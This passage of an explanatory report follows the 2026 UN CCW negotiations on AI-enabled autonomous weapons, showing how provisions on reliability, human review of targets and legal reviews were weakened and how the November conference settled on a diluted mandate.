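The summer draft came closer to a standard for certification because it also called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates then argued about how strong those words should be. In the United Nations transcript, Australia and Singapore ask for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine supports keeping predictability and reliability, arguing that any responsible commander would want them. Britain wants to drop "traceable" and refer only to explainability because it considers the two closely related. They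 differ for the munition, though, because a record of where the model's training images came from might reveal that someone had tampered with them, while an explanation of why it scored a vehicle at 0.93 wouldn't.

Delegates also disagreed about simulation and updates. Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored before "simulations", while Britain thought tests should include simulations only "when necessary". Britain also proposed that states review modifications with a "material" impact, a term it said was more familiar to weapons lawyers. Under any of these wordings, the state that owns the weapon would decide whether an update that fixes 300 errors and creates 200 needs another review.

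### What the September report left out

The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. In the last stage of the talks, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours proposing changes in a closed meeting, according to InternetUA's *РФ і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

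Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists most of what was removed from the final text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also drawing on the Washington Post, reports that human review of targets was removed too.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must" in the text on the last day, according to Türkiye |
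| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Not mentioned | In the summer draft, then removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially the laws of war | Only the laws of war |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Human check on targets | A human assesses legal obligations, particularly the effects of selecting and attacking targets | A requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI removed |

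The stronger verb for legal reviews may change little. Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, said that it read every "must" in the text as referring to duties a state already had. On that reading, a state with no duty to review its weapons would not acquire one. Ukraine had earlier been more hopeful, saying that a clear paragraph could help reviews become a general standard. It said that some states outside the protocol review their weapons well, while some members have no review procedure.

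The loss of "predictable" and "reliable" is the most serious one for certification. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the September meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But an army could meet that requirement if it knew that its munition makes ten unintended engagements in a hundred attacks behind the front. Keeping the word "reliable" would at least have given critics a basis for objecting to such a weapon.

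The report does affirm that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and it describes an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In den Bosch also recorded the group's understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it chooses its own targets within a class set by people. The loitering munition would count, and so presumably would a version sold as semi-autonomous with its autonomous mode switched off.

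### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

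Before the conference, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In late October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the United Nations.

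The CCW decides by consensus, not by votes like that, so one member can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened over the final night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still included "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

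The expert group has a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, states have postponed deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until they finish drafting it.

The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. Russia said that existing law already governs these weapons, and delegates heard that its representatives had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. China had said in September that it supported continuously developing rules for new technologies by consensus.

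Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. By Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion.

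The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and repeated its call to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

The mandate could still produce a binding protocol, but either the United States or Russia can block one at any stage. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this, negotiating their own treaties outside the CCW in 1997 and 2008. Without the consensus rule, a similar treaty on machine-learning weapons could set an error limit, require outside inspection and ban weapons that target people. But the United States, Russia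 and China never joined either earlier treaty and would probably stay out of this one, leaving their own reviews as the main check on their weapons.
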